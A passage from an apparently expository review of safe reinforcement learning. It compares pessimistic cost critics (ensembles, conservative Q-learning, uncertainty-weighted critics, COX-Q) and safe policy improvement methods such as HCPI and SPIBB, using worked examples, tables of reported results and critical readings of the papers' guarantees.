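One substitute is an ensemble, which is a set of critics trained on the same task from different random starting parameters. Where there are plenty of data, training pulls all the critics towards the same answer. Where there are few, each one extrapolates in its own way. The spread of their predictions therefore serves as a rough measure of ignorance, and the pessimistic estimate is

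$$\tilde Q_c(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. If five critics rate an action at 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation about 0.105. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate rises from the edge of the budget to about twice the budget. The same idea works for models that predict the next state, and Wendl and colleagues use a penalty of that kind in their method SOOPER.

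Unlike the count-based margin, this one has no general formula connecting $\beta$ to a probability of error. It also fails when the critics are wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot trains five critics only on records of the detour, where every cost was 0. All five can fit the data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, including at the ledge, and their agreement would look like confidence. Li and colleagues name a related weakness as the main limitation of their ensemble. Their critics pool predictions during training, which may make them too similar on unfamiliar inputs. One remedy they suggest is to add a fixed random function to each critic, so that the predictions differ until training data make them agree.

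### Rating untried actions as worse

Bharadhwaj and colleagues took a different route and built the caution into the critic's training. Their starting point was conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of records without further interaction. That method keeps an agent from overrating the reward of actions that the records do not contain. They reversed the sign of its penalty so that the critic would overrate the danger of such actions instead. At each update the critic minimises

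$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - B(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the log of recorded steps, $\pi$ is the learner and $B(s,a)$ is the Bellman target. The first term raises the estimated danger of the actions that the learner would now choose in the recorded states. The second lowers the estimate for the actions actually in the log, and the third is the usual Bellman error, which ties the estimates to the observed costs. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strong the first two terms are. If the learner chooses actions in the same proportions as the log, those two terms cancel.

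With a table of estimates, setting the derivative to zero shows what one update does:

$$Q_c(s,a) = B(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Suppose the log at the ledge contains 90 per cent careful steps and 10 per cent fast ones, while the learner now chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for the fast step rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but the estimate for the careful step falls from 0.05 to about 0.03. The average danger of the learner's behaviour goes up from 0.125 to 0.21. The estimates are therefore pessimistic on average over the learner's actions, and a single action can still come out too low.

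The formula also depends only on proportions, so ten recorded steps and ten thousand with the same mix get the same correction. The critic therefore does not become less cautious as evidence accumulates, as it would with a count-based margin. If the log contains no examples of an action, nothing holds the estimate down and it rises to its ceiling, which is 1 for a probability. A robot that has only ever taken the detour would rate the turn onto the shortcut as certain failure. That deals with the coverage problem, but the robot would learn nothing about the ledge.

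The critic then screens the learner's actions, much as in the SQRL method of Srinivasan and colleagues, but with a threshold $\epsilon$ that changes between rounds of training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(d - \hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $d$ is the permitted probability of failure in an episode and $\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}})$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $d = 0.03$ and $\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous failure rate was above $d$, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. In practice the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated probability of failure, even if none passes. It has no trusted policy to fall back on, so early in training it may take an action whose estimate is above the threshold.

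The method also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which makes it possible to use an existing bound on how much the failure rate can rise after an update.

The method needs little from its designer beyond a flag that marks failures, and it assumes no safe baseline. Bharadhwaj and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that require a default safe controller, and they accept that an agent learning from such a flag alone has to fail a few times.

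They tested it on five simulated tasks with episodes of 500 steps:

- A point-shaped agent crosses a maze with traps and dies after spending 25 steps in them.
- A car with more complex steering does the same.
- A robot arm pushes an upright block across a table without toppling it.
- The arm pushes a block without letting it leave a rectangle of 15 by 35 centimetres.
- A four-legged robot walks as fast as it can without falling.

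Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. They compared their method with an ordinary learner with no safety mechanism, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization (an earlier method that limits expected cost at each update), and a critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks in place of the conservative objective. The last two also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Each result averages four runs.

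The researchers still observed "quite a few" failures when they set the permitted probability of failure to zero. They attributed these to the critic being inaccurate early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely. Failure rates dropped quickly after about 500 episodes, but a physical robot might not survive that long.

The researchers tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the pessimism, and found nearly the same performance with each. Since a hundredfold change made so little difference, the screening of actions or the small policy steps may account for much of the improvement. The robot walking task was so hard that every method started with a controller already trained to keep the robot standing. This controller is close to a safe baseline, although the robot could not fall back on it later. In another test, the researchers gave the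 car 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe before training, and its failures fell further. A log from a baseline policy could serve the same purpose if it included some unsafe steps.

### When caution flattens the signal

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that this approach makes agents too timid. An inflated estimate causes two problems. First, if the critic rates every action as too dangerous, the agent rejects harmless ones. Second, the learner uses the slope of the critic's output to decide how to change its actions, and an inflated estimate can flatten that slope. Suppose the true risk at the ledge rises from 0.05 to 0.2 as the robot steps faster. If the critic rates every speed at 0.9, the slope is zero, and the learner gets no indication that slowing down would help. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't fix this, because it multiplies a slope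 of zero.

Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, adds pessimism mainly where the critic has little information. It measures this with the score

$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \eta I\Big)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the critic's output for $(s,a)$ with respect to its parameters, the $g_i$ are the same gradients for the steps in the current training batch, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The score is high when the batch contains few steps that would adjust the same parameters. In a table, where each pair of state and action has its own parameter, it reduces to $1/(n+\eta)$, with $n$ the number of times the pair occurs in the batch. Its square root is then the familiar $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the score extends the idea of a count to a neural network. But it covers only the current batch, so it can be high for a step that is common in the full log.

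The method multiplies the pessimistic part of the training objective by $\log(1+u)$, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above the batch average. It compares each recorded action with alternatives drawn at random from all possible actions. The stated reason is that a learner that avoids danger would propose too few dangerous actions. This part of the objective is described as making the critic more cautious, but the printed formula has the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower the estimates for the random alternatives and raise the one for the recorded action. The error may be only in the text.

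A second procedure, called refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty. It takes the most uncertain steps in the batch, averages the costs of their nearest well-understood neighbours, and moves the critic's estimates towards that average, up to a limit. As described, the average uses immediate costs, although the critic predicts expected future cost. The neighbours of the turn onto the shortcut all have an immediate cost of 0, so refinement would lower the estimate for that turn, where data are scarce. In the experiments, average cost was nevertheless lower with refinement than without it on all six tasks.

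Bethell and colleagues compared four agents that used the same learning algorithm, running each five times. The first had no critic, the second an ordinary cost critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, the third a conservative critic, and the fourth the new critic. In the first four tasks, a car drives to a goal or presses a button among hazards. In the fifth, a robot arm reaches for a target, and in the sixth, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. Each cell gives the average cost per episode during training, followed by the average reward.

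| Task and budget | No critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.01 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2, 5.0 | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
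| FetchReach, 5.0 | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

In a three-page conference version, Bethell and colleagues specify that their headline reduction in violations, nearly 40 per cent on CarButton1, is relative to the agent with no critic, which makes no attempt to be safe. The new critic's cost on that task was 8 per cent higher than the conservative critic's. On the other three car tasks it was 3 to 7 per cent lower, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The differences were larger for the arm (18 per cent) and the running robot (93 per cent). The reward results are stronger, since the new critic earned clearly more than the conservative one on both button tasks and the arm task. It still exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks.

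The other headline figure, an 83 per cent reduction in the error of the cost gradient, comes from CarGoal2 alone. The researchers compared the slope of each critic's cost map with that of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one, and the 83 per cent is relative to the ordinary critic. The conservative critic's error is the best direct evidence for the objection, because it is larger than that of the ordinary critic, which has no added caution. However, the conservative critic was the best of the three at separating hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic. Bethell and colleagues attribute this result to uniform inflation of the cost, but adding the same amount everywhere would not change the difference between hazardous and safe areas.

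The rewards also count against the simple version of the objection. The conservative critic earned more than the ordinary critic on four of six tasks, so added pessimism did not generally make the agent more timid. When the researchers tested the trained agents in ten further runs, the agent with the ordinary critic froze on CarButton2, incurring no cost but never pressing the right button. A critic can evidently discourage action without any deliberate bias. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80 per cent of those runs and the agent with the new critic in all of them, but their average costs were 14.1 and 13.6, far over the budget of 5.

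### Underestimated cost in reused data

Li and colleagues' experiments show the opposite fault, underestimating cost, persisting even in a method designed to remove it. Their method, COX-Q, is off-policy, so it keeps learning from steps recorded under earlier policies. On-policy methods discard those steps after each update and therefore need far more interaction. Off-policy methods suit an agent for which every step carries some risk, but they have a poor record of staying within cost limits. Li and colleagues attribute this record to underestimated costs and exploration that ignores cost.

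Each of COX-Q's five cost critics predicts a distribution of total cost as 25 or 32 quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. To counter underestimation, the method pools these predictions and can drop the lowest before averaging. The researchers dropped low cost predictions only on tasks with a speed limit. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, dropping too many hindered learning. There, they trained the policy against the average of the worst half of the predicted outcomes, and raised that average where the critics disagreed.

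COX-Q handles exploration separately. It shifts each action in the direction predicted to increase reward, and shortens the shift if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, it searches for a direction that improves both reward and cost. It sets the length of the shift from the mean of the critics' predictions, without a pessimistic margin, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule cannot control cost while the critics are inaccurate.

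On four simulated robots that incurred a cost of 1 for each step over a speed limit, the method kept costs near or below the budget during training, especially from the middle of training onwards. On five navigation tasks, the critics underestimated cost early on, and the agents exceeded their cost limit of 10 in both training and testing. The critics' bias later shrank to about zero, while the comparison methods were either too pessimistic or unstable. Replacing the exploration rule with simpler ones made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is underestimating them, not how the agent explores.

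They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic. The comparison included CPPOPID, an on-policy method; SACLag, an off-policy method with a multiplier on cost; CAL, which adds deliberately conservative cost estimates; and a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without a limit on cost. The first figure in each table cell is the number of collisions and departures from the road during 512,000 training steps. The second is the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives afterwards.

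| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 3,697 / 331 | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 |
| SACLag | 1,570 / 194 | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 186 | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC version | 3,215 / 97 | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

COX-Q had the best overall record in the test drives. In the 2,000 overtaking drives, the ORAC version had two fewer collisions but ran out of time 887 times. But during training, CAL had the fewest unsafe events in all three scenarios, and COX-Q had about 16 per cent more in total. The more conservative estimates would therefore have been the better choice for a car learning on a real road. However, each method was trained only once, and even CAL's 739 events at the intersection are far more than any real car could survive. The counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps,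 when the critics had the least data.

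## Improving on the baseline from the data it collects

All the methods in the previous section let the learner act while its cost estimates were still poor, and even the most cautious caused hundreds of collisions in simulated traffic. A slower approach avoids this by having the baseline act alone and log what happens. An algorithm then computes a new policy from the log without taking any actions. The operator deploys that policy only if a statistical guarantee supports it, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

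The schedule makes different promises at different times. While the baseline collects data, the agent is exactly as safe as the baseline, however bad the estimates are. The statistical guarantee concerns only the policy that comes next. Researchers call this safe policy improvement, and in its usual form it concerns reward:

$$\Pr\big(J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_0) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\zeta$ is the shortfall the operator will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one log in twenty may be misleading enough to produce a policy that falls short of the baseline by more than $\zeta$. That policy would then act in every episode until someone replaced it.

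### Testing a new policy on old data

Importance sampling estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting episodes that the baseline has already completed. Episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce count for more. If episode $i$ had total reward $R_i$, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat J_r(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_0(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

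where the product runs over the steps of episode $i$. The same formula works for costs. Suppose a different baseline does cross the ledge, stepping carefully 90 per cent of the time and fast 10 per cent, and a new policy would do each half the time. A fast crossing gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and a careful one $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. If 1,000 logged crossings contain 20 falls from fast steps and 45 from careful ones, the estimated risk of the new policy is $(20\times 5 + 45\times 0.56)/1000 \approx 0.125$. This is the correct figure, and the robot never had to run the new policy to obtain it.

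The weights can become very large in long episodes. If the new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode's weight is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and that one episode can dominate the average. The operator therefore needs a lower bound on the new policy's reward as well as an estimate.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such bounds to test whether a policy should be deployed. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm returns a policy only if the lower bound on its performance reaches the minimum. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

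Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. The first is a concentration inequality, which makes no assumptions beyond those of the decision process but tends to be too cautious. The second is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a normal distribution. The third is the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 artificial samples from the log to see how much the average varies. They call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it uses either of the last two, because those methods rely on assumptions that are reasonable but usually false. In a check with 100,000 trials on skewed artificial data, the concentration inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The bootstrap did so about 5 per cent of the time, which is the error rate they had allowed.

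The test must also use data that wasn't used to choose the policy. Otherwise, when many policies are compared, a bad one could pass by luck, as with the ten ways across the ledge. The algorithm therefore uses a fifth of the episodes to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it once. With so few episodes, the search can pick a candidate that looks good only by luck and then fails the test. To prevent this, one version of the algorithm searches only mixtures of the original policy and a new one, and sets the proportions by cross-validation.

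Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a small grid, on a standard problem where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data. They set $\delta$ to 0.05. For the car, the version with the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation, while the bootstrap version needed as few as 50. Wrongly accepted policies were rarer than allowed, with none on the grid or in advertising and fewer than 0.6 per cent for the car, although the advertising results come from only ten trials. The minimum performance in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the one it replaces.

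### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Testing a whole policy at once can lead to rejecting well-supported changes because of one poorly understood action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that decides separately for each state and action whether the logged data justify a change. SPIBB also avoids the product of ratios used in importance sampling. The paper cites earlier work showing that methods based on this product need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

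SPIBB first counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. It also builds a model of the environment from the log, using observed frequencies as transition probabilities and average rewards as rewards. If a pair's count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$ set by the designer, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those whose counts meet the threshold. It then recalculates the values for the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

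Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions. They also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too few visits, so neither version takes it more often than the baseline did. The variant drops action 1 because it looks bad, while SPIBB keeps it because an action with little data may be better than it looks.

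The rule can improve only a baseline that varies its behaviour. The robot's original baseline always takes the detour, so the turn onto the shortcut has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, and the policy SPIBB produces never takes it. This is the coverage problem again, though here it lowers reward without causing harm. A baseline that occasionally took the shortcut would give SPIBB data on it, but the robot would sometimes fall while collecting that data.

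### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\hat J_r$ denote expected reward in the estimated model, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a policy's expected total reward. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J_r(\pi) - \hat J_r(\pi_0)\big).$$

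The square root, $e$, limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities for every pair above the threshold. An error of this size at each step can accumulate over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, changing a policy's estimated reward by at most $2eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The estimates for the new policy and the baseline can be off by this much in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 4. The second part of the formula subtracts the improvement the model predicts.

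Pairs below the threshold don't add to the error because the new policy copies the baseline there, and the log already records what happens when the baseline acts. The proof treats a run of copied actions as part of the outcome of the last well-sampled action before it. An earlier form of the guarantee, from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), has a similar error term but needs enough data on every pair. In every SPIBB experiment, some pairs had too few visits for the earlier bound to guarantee anything.

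Laroche and colleagues' first test problem shows how large the numbers are. It is a grid of 25 cells with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Reaching the goal earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, so $V_{\max} = 1$. The baseline's expected reward is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6. Suppose the operator wants a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. Without counting any predicted improvement, the theorem requires

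$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta} = \frac{32}{0.01\times 0.0025}\times 24.9 \approx 32\text{ million}$$

visits to a pair before the policy may change there. A predicted improvement of 0.2, which is as much as the baseline can really gain, lowers this to about 3.5 million.

In the experiments, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. With a threshold of 20, the error term is about 126. The baseline earns only 0.4 and no policy can earn less than zero, so every policy meets a guarantee of losing no more than 126. The theorem shows why copying the baseline helps and how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it does not certify any of the policies in the experiments. The only evidence for their safety is the experimental results.

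### What the experiments found

On the grid, a move goes in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs for each size of data set and trained a policy on each log with every method. They compared the methods by average performance and by the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs, which is the better measure of safety.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats the estimated model as accurate, improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log contained only one or two examples of them. If those happened to turn out well, the model assigned the action a high value and the learner adopted it. SPIBB avoided these failures, with only slight losses when the threshold was low and the log had just ten episodes. The variant did better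 than SPIBB, although no proof covers it. A method that planned for the worst case in every plausible environment learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of pursuing the goal.

Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states (25 according to the appendix) and four actions, and baselines ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a poor baseline and little data, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better. Only the two SPIBB methods were acceptable in the worst 1 per cent of runs when the baseline was very good, and even they sometimes lost about half as much reward as a perfect policy would have gained. Laroche and colleagues write that the theory predicts this loss, but at a threshold of 10 the theorem does not limit the loss.

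They also collected logs on the grid with a random policy, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the baseline produced the data. SPIBB still did better than the other methods, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the logs had 20 episodes or fewer. They then combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of distance between states. The network did much worse than the baseline without SPIBB. With SPIBB, average performance improved at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst tenth of runs improved at thresholds from 8 upwards.

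These comparisons show that a small threshold can work well, but the researchers used the true environment to measure how each threshold performed. An operator with one log and a real robot can't tune the threshold this way, and the value the theorem gives is far too large to use.

### Relaxing the rule and tightening the bound

SPIBB allows either any change to an action's probability or none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the permitted change depend on the amount of data instead. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

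$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big| \le \tau,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about an action and $\tau$ is a fixed allowance. A small change to an uncertain action can use as much of the allowance as a large change to a familiar one.

They prove that the loss is at most $\tau V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if, in every state of the estimated model, taking one action from the new policy and then following the baseline is at least as good as following the baseline throughout. The uncertainty here is $e(s,a)=\sqrt{(2/N)\ln(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta)}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to $(s,a)$. It is much smaller because it lacks the factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$. On the 25-cell grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires $\tau = 0.005$. With 100 visits to each of two actions, the policy could then shift about 0.6 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Shifting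 all of it would take about 2.4 million visits to each. These figures are better than SPIBB's but still impractical, and the theorem permits only one round of improvement.

A second theorem covers repeated rounds, but it assumes that the state-action pairs likely to follow an action are not much more uncertain than the action itself. This can fail because a rarely taken action usually leads to rarely visited states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that the assumption rarely holds.

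Both methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which may be unknown if people chose the actions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with the frequencies in the log. The failure probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 2\delta'$, where $\delta'$ covers mistakes about the baseline, and the permitted loss grows by

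$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $n$ is the number of episodes. On the grid, with $\delta' = 0.05$, keeping this addition to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes. Simão and colleagues found little loss of performance in experiments, so the price of not knowing the baseline seems to be much lower in practice than in theory.

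However, their estimate assigns equal probability to every action in states missing from the log. If a robot following this estimate accidentally reached an unrecorded ledge, it would step at random, while the real baseline might have stepped carefully. Having the baseline itself is worth more for safety than the reward comparison suggests, because a working controller can act sensibly in states its log does not cover.

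Wienhöft and colleagues reduced the theoretical count without changing the algorithm. The factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ arises because an action might lead to any of the $|\mathcal S|$ states. They replace one step with many possible outcomes by a chain of steps with two: the agent moves to the first state or not, and if not, to the second or not, and so on. The chain has the same probabilities as the original step, so every policy keeps its value. It exists only in the proof, where it removes the exponential factor. A second bound exploits the fact that each link in the chain is like a coin toss, for which sharper statistics are available. Their formulas give these counts for a problem with four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, a discount factor of 0.95, a shortfall of 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence:

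| Bound | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 32 million | 100 million |
| Two outcomes per step | 17 million | 21 million |
| Two outcomes, sharper statistics | 12 million | 16 million |

The original count grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with its logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues still call the required amounts of data infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they chose a small threshold for SPIBB, calculated the loss it permits, and reran the algorithm with the lower thresholds that their bounds give for the same loss. On the grid, the sharpest bound allowed improvement from about half as much data. But the permitted loss was far larger than any possible loss, so the comparison mainly shows that a lower threshold worked well, which someone could have chosen by hand without the bounds.

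### From reward to cost

All of these guarantees concern reward, so a policy like the fast crossing at the ledge can satisfy them and still be more dangerous than the baseline. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the new policy to be nearly as good as the baseline on each of several measures separately, and it treats a cost as a negative reward. The user can weight the measures to set what the agent maximises, but a gain on one cannot offset a loss on another.

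Their algorithm adds a condition to the soft version of SPIBB. In every state and for every measure, the new action probabilities must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no measure then worsens by more than $\tau V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For cost, this means

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_0) + \zeta_c,$$

where $\zeta_c$ is that error term. The new policy therefore stays within the safety budget $d$ if $\zeta_c$ is no larger than the slack $\kappa$.

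Satija and colleagues also describe an extension to a fixed budget, which allows the new policy to spend some of the slack on purpose. The estimated increase in cost plus the error term must fit within it:

$$\hat J_c(\pi) - \hat J_c(\pi_0) + \xi \le \kappa,$$

where $\xi$ is the error term. If the robot's slack is 0.1 and $\xi$ is 0.04, the operator can accept a policy with an estimated increase of up to 0.06. The baseline's own cost also has to come from data, so the operator should use a pessimistic estimate of it when calculating the slack. If no policy meets the condition, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

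They also extended Thomas and colleagues' test. With $m$ measures, each lower bound uses a failure probability of $\delta/m$, so that all of them hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. But if the baseline always takes the detour and the new policy always takes the shortcut, importance sampling gives every logged episode a weight of zero, so the new policy's estimated cost is zero. Thomas and colleagues note that this mismatch leads to an underestimate, which is harmless for a reward that is never negative but dangerous for a cost. The operator can avoid this danger by scoring each episode as 1 for no fall and 0 for a fall. The estimated chance of a safe crossing is then zero, and the new policy fails the test.

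Satija and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random grids of 100 cells each, with pits in about 30 per cent of the cells. They counted a failure whenever the new policy took longer to reach the goal than the baseline or spent more time in pits. Maximising a weighted sum of the two measures failed often, however large the log was. A method that added the condition for each measure but left out the limit on uncertain changes still failed often when the log was small. Both full methods kept failures below the permitted 10 per cent, although the SPIBB version failed more often when its allowance was loosened. With a well-tuned allowance, the SPIBB version also improved on the baseline more than the importance sampling version did from the same data.

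Their second experiment used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. One measure was survival, scored 100 for a patient who lived and $-100$ for one who died. The other penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times in the same state. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors. An ordinary learner that maximised survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of these 722 states, while a policy from the new method that weighted both measures equally recommended them in 93.

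The ordinary learner's estimated survival score was 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the doctors. A score that high would mean that nearly every patient lived, so it more likely reflects errors in evaluating the policy from old records. When set to maximise survival alone, the new method scored 66.1 and gave rare treatments slightly less often than the doctors did. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use in intensive care. The second measure tracks how unusual a treatment is rather than how harmful it is, so the experiment shows that the method can keep a policy close to common practice but doesn't show whether that practice is safe.

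### Deploying again and again

An operator who has replaced the baseline once will usually want to do it again, because a better policy collects more useful data. Thomas and colleagues built a version of their algorithm that repeatedly runs the best accepted policy, adds its episodes to the log and searches for a new candidate. On the car problem, using the t-test or the bootstrap with 200 episodes from the baseline alone produced a policy with a normalised reward of about 0.6. The repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of episodes.

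But the failure probability applies to each deployment. With 100 deployments and a 5 per cent chance of failure each time, the guarantee allows five failures on average. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 per cent. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$, or 10 per cent here. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ or 1, whichever is smaller. For 100 rounds at 5 per cent, the corrected bound is 1, which is uninformative.

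The remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of deployments. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 rounds at 5 per cent, each round must use $\delta = 0.0005$. The extra data required is manageable. Keeping the Hoeffding margin from the previous section the same size takes about 2.5 times as much data, and SPIBB's theorem on the 25-cell grid requires only 18 per cent more visits. If the number of rounds is unknown, round $k$ can use $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these fractions never add up to more than $\delta$.

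Two other errors can build up over repeated rounds. If each new policy may be 0.01 worse than the last, the 100th can be 1.0 worse than the original. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by fixing the minimum performance at their estimate for the initial policy. The second error comes from reusing test data. Their proof requires fresh test episodes after each accepted policy, but they recommend keeping the old ones because a larger test set gives tighter bounds. By then the old episodes have influenced which policies the algorithm considers, so the test is no longer independent. They expected this effect to be small, and the error rates below 0.6 per cent come from the version that reuses data.

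### Learning online without falling behind the baseline

Waiting for a full log before every change is slow. Conservative exploration lets the learner act during data collection, provided that total reward never falls too far behind what the baseline would have earned. The idea comes from conservative bandits, the one-step problems described earlier. For a baseline with positive reward and a tolerated fraction $\alpha$, the condition after every episode $t$ is

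$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} J_r(\pi_k) \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,J_r(\pi_0).$$

Before each episode, the agent can calculate a pessimistic estimate of a new policy's reward. It runs that policy if the total reward would still satisfy the condition under this estimate, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Suppose the baseline's reward is 10 per episode, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and an untried policy's reward might be zero. After nine baseline episodes the total is 90, exactly what the condition requires after ten, so the agent can try the new policy once. As the agent learns more about the policy, the pessimistic estimate rises and the agent can use the policy more often.

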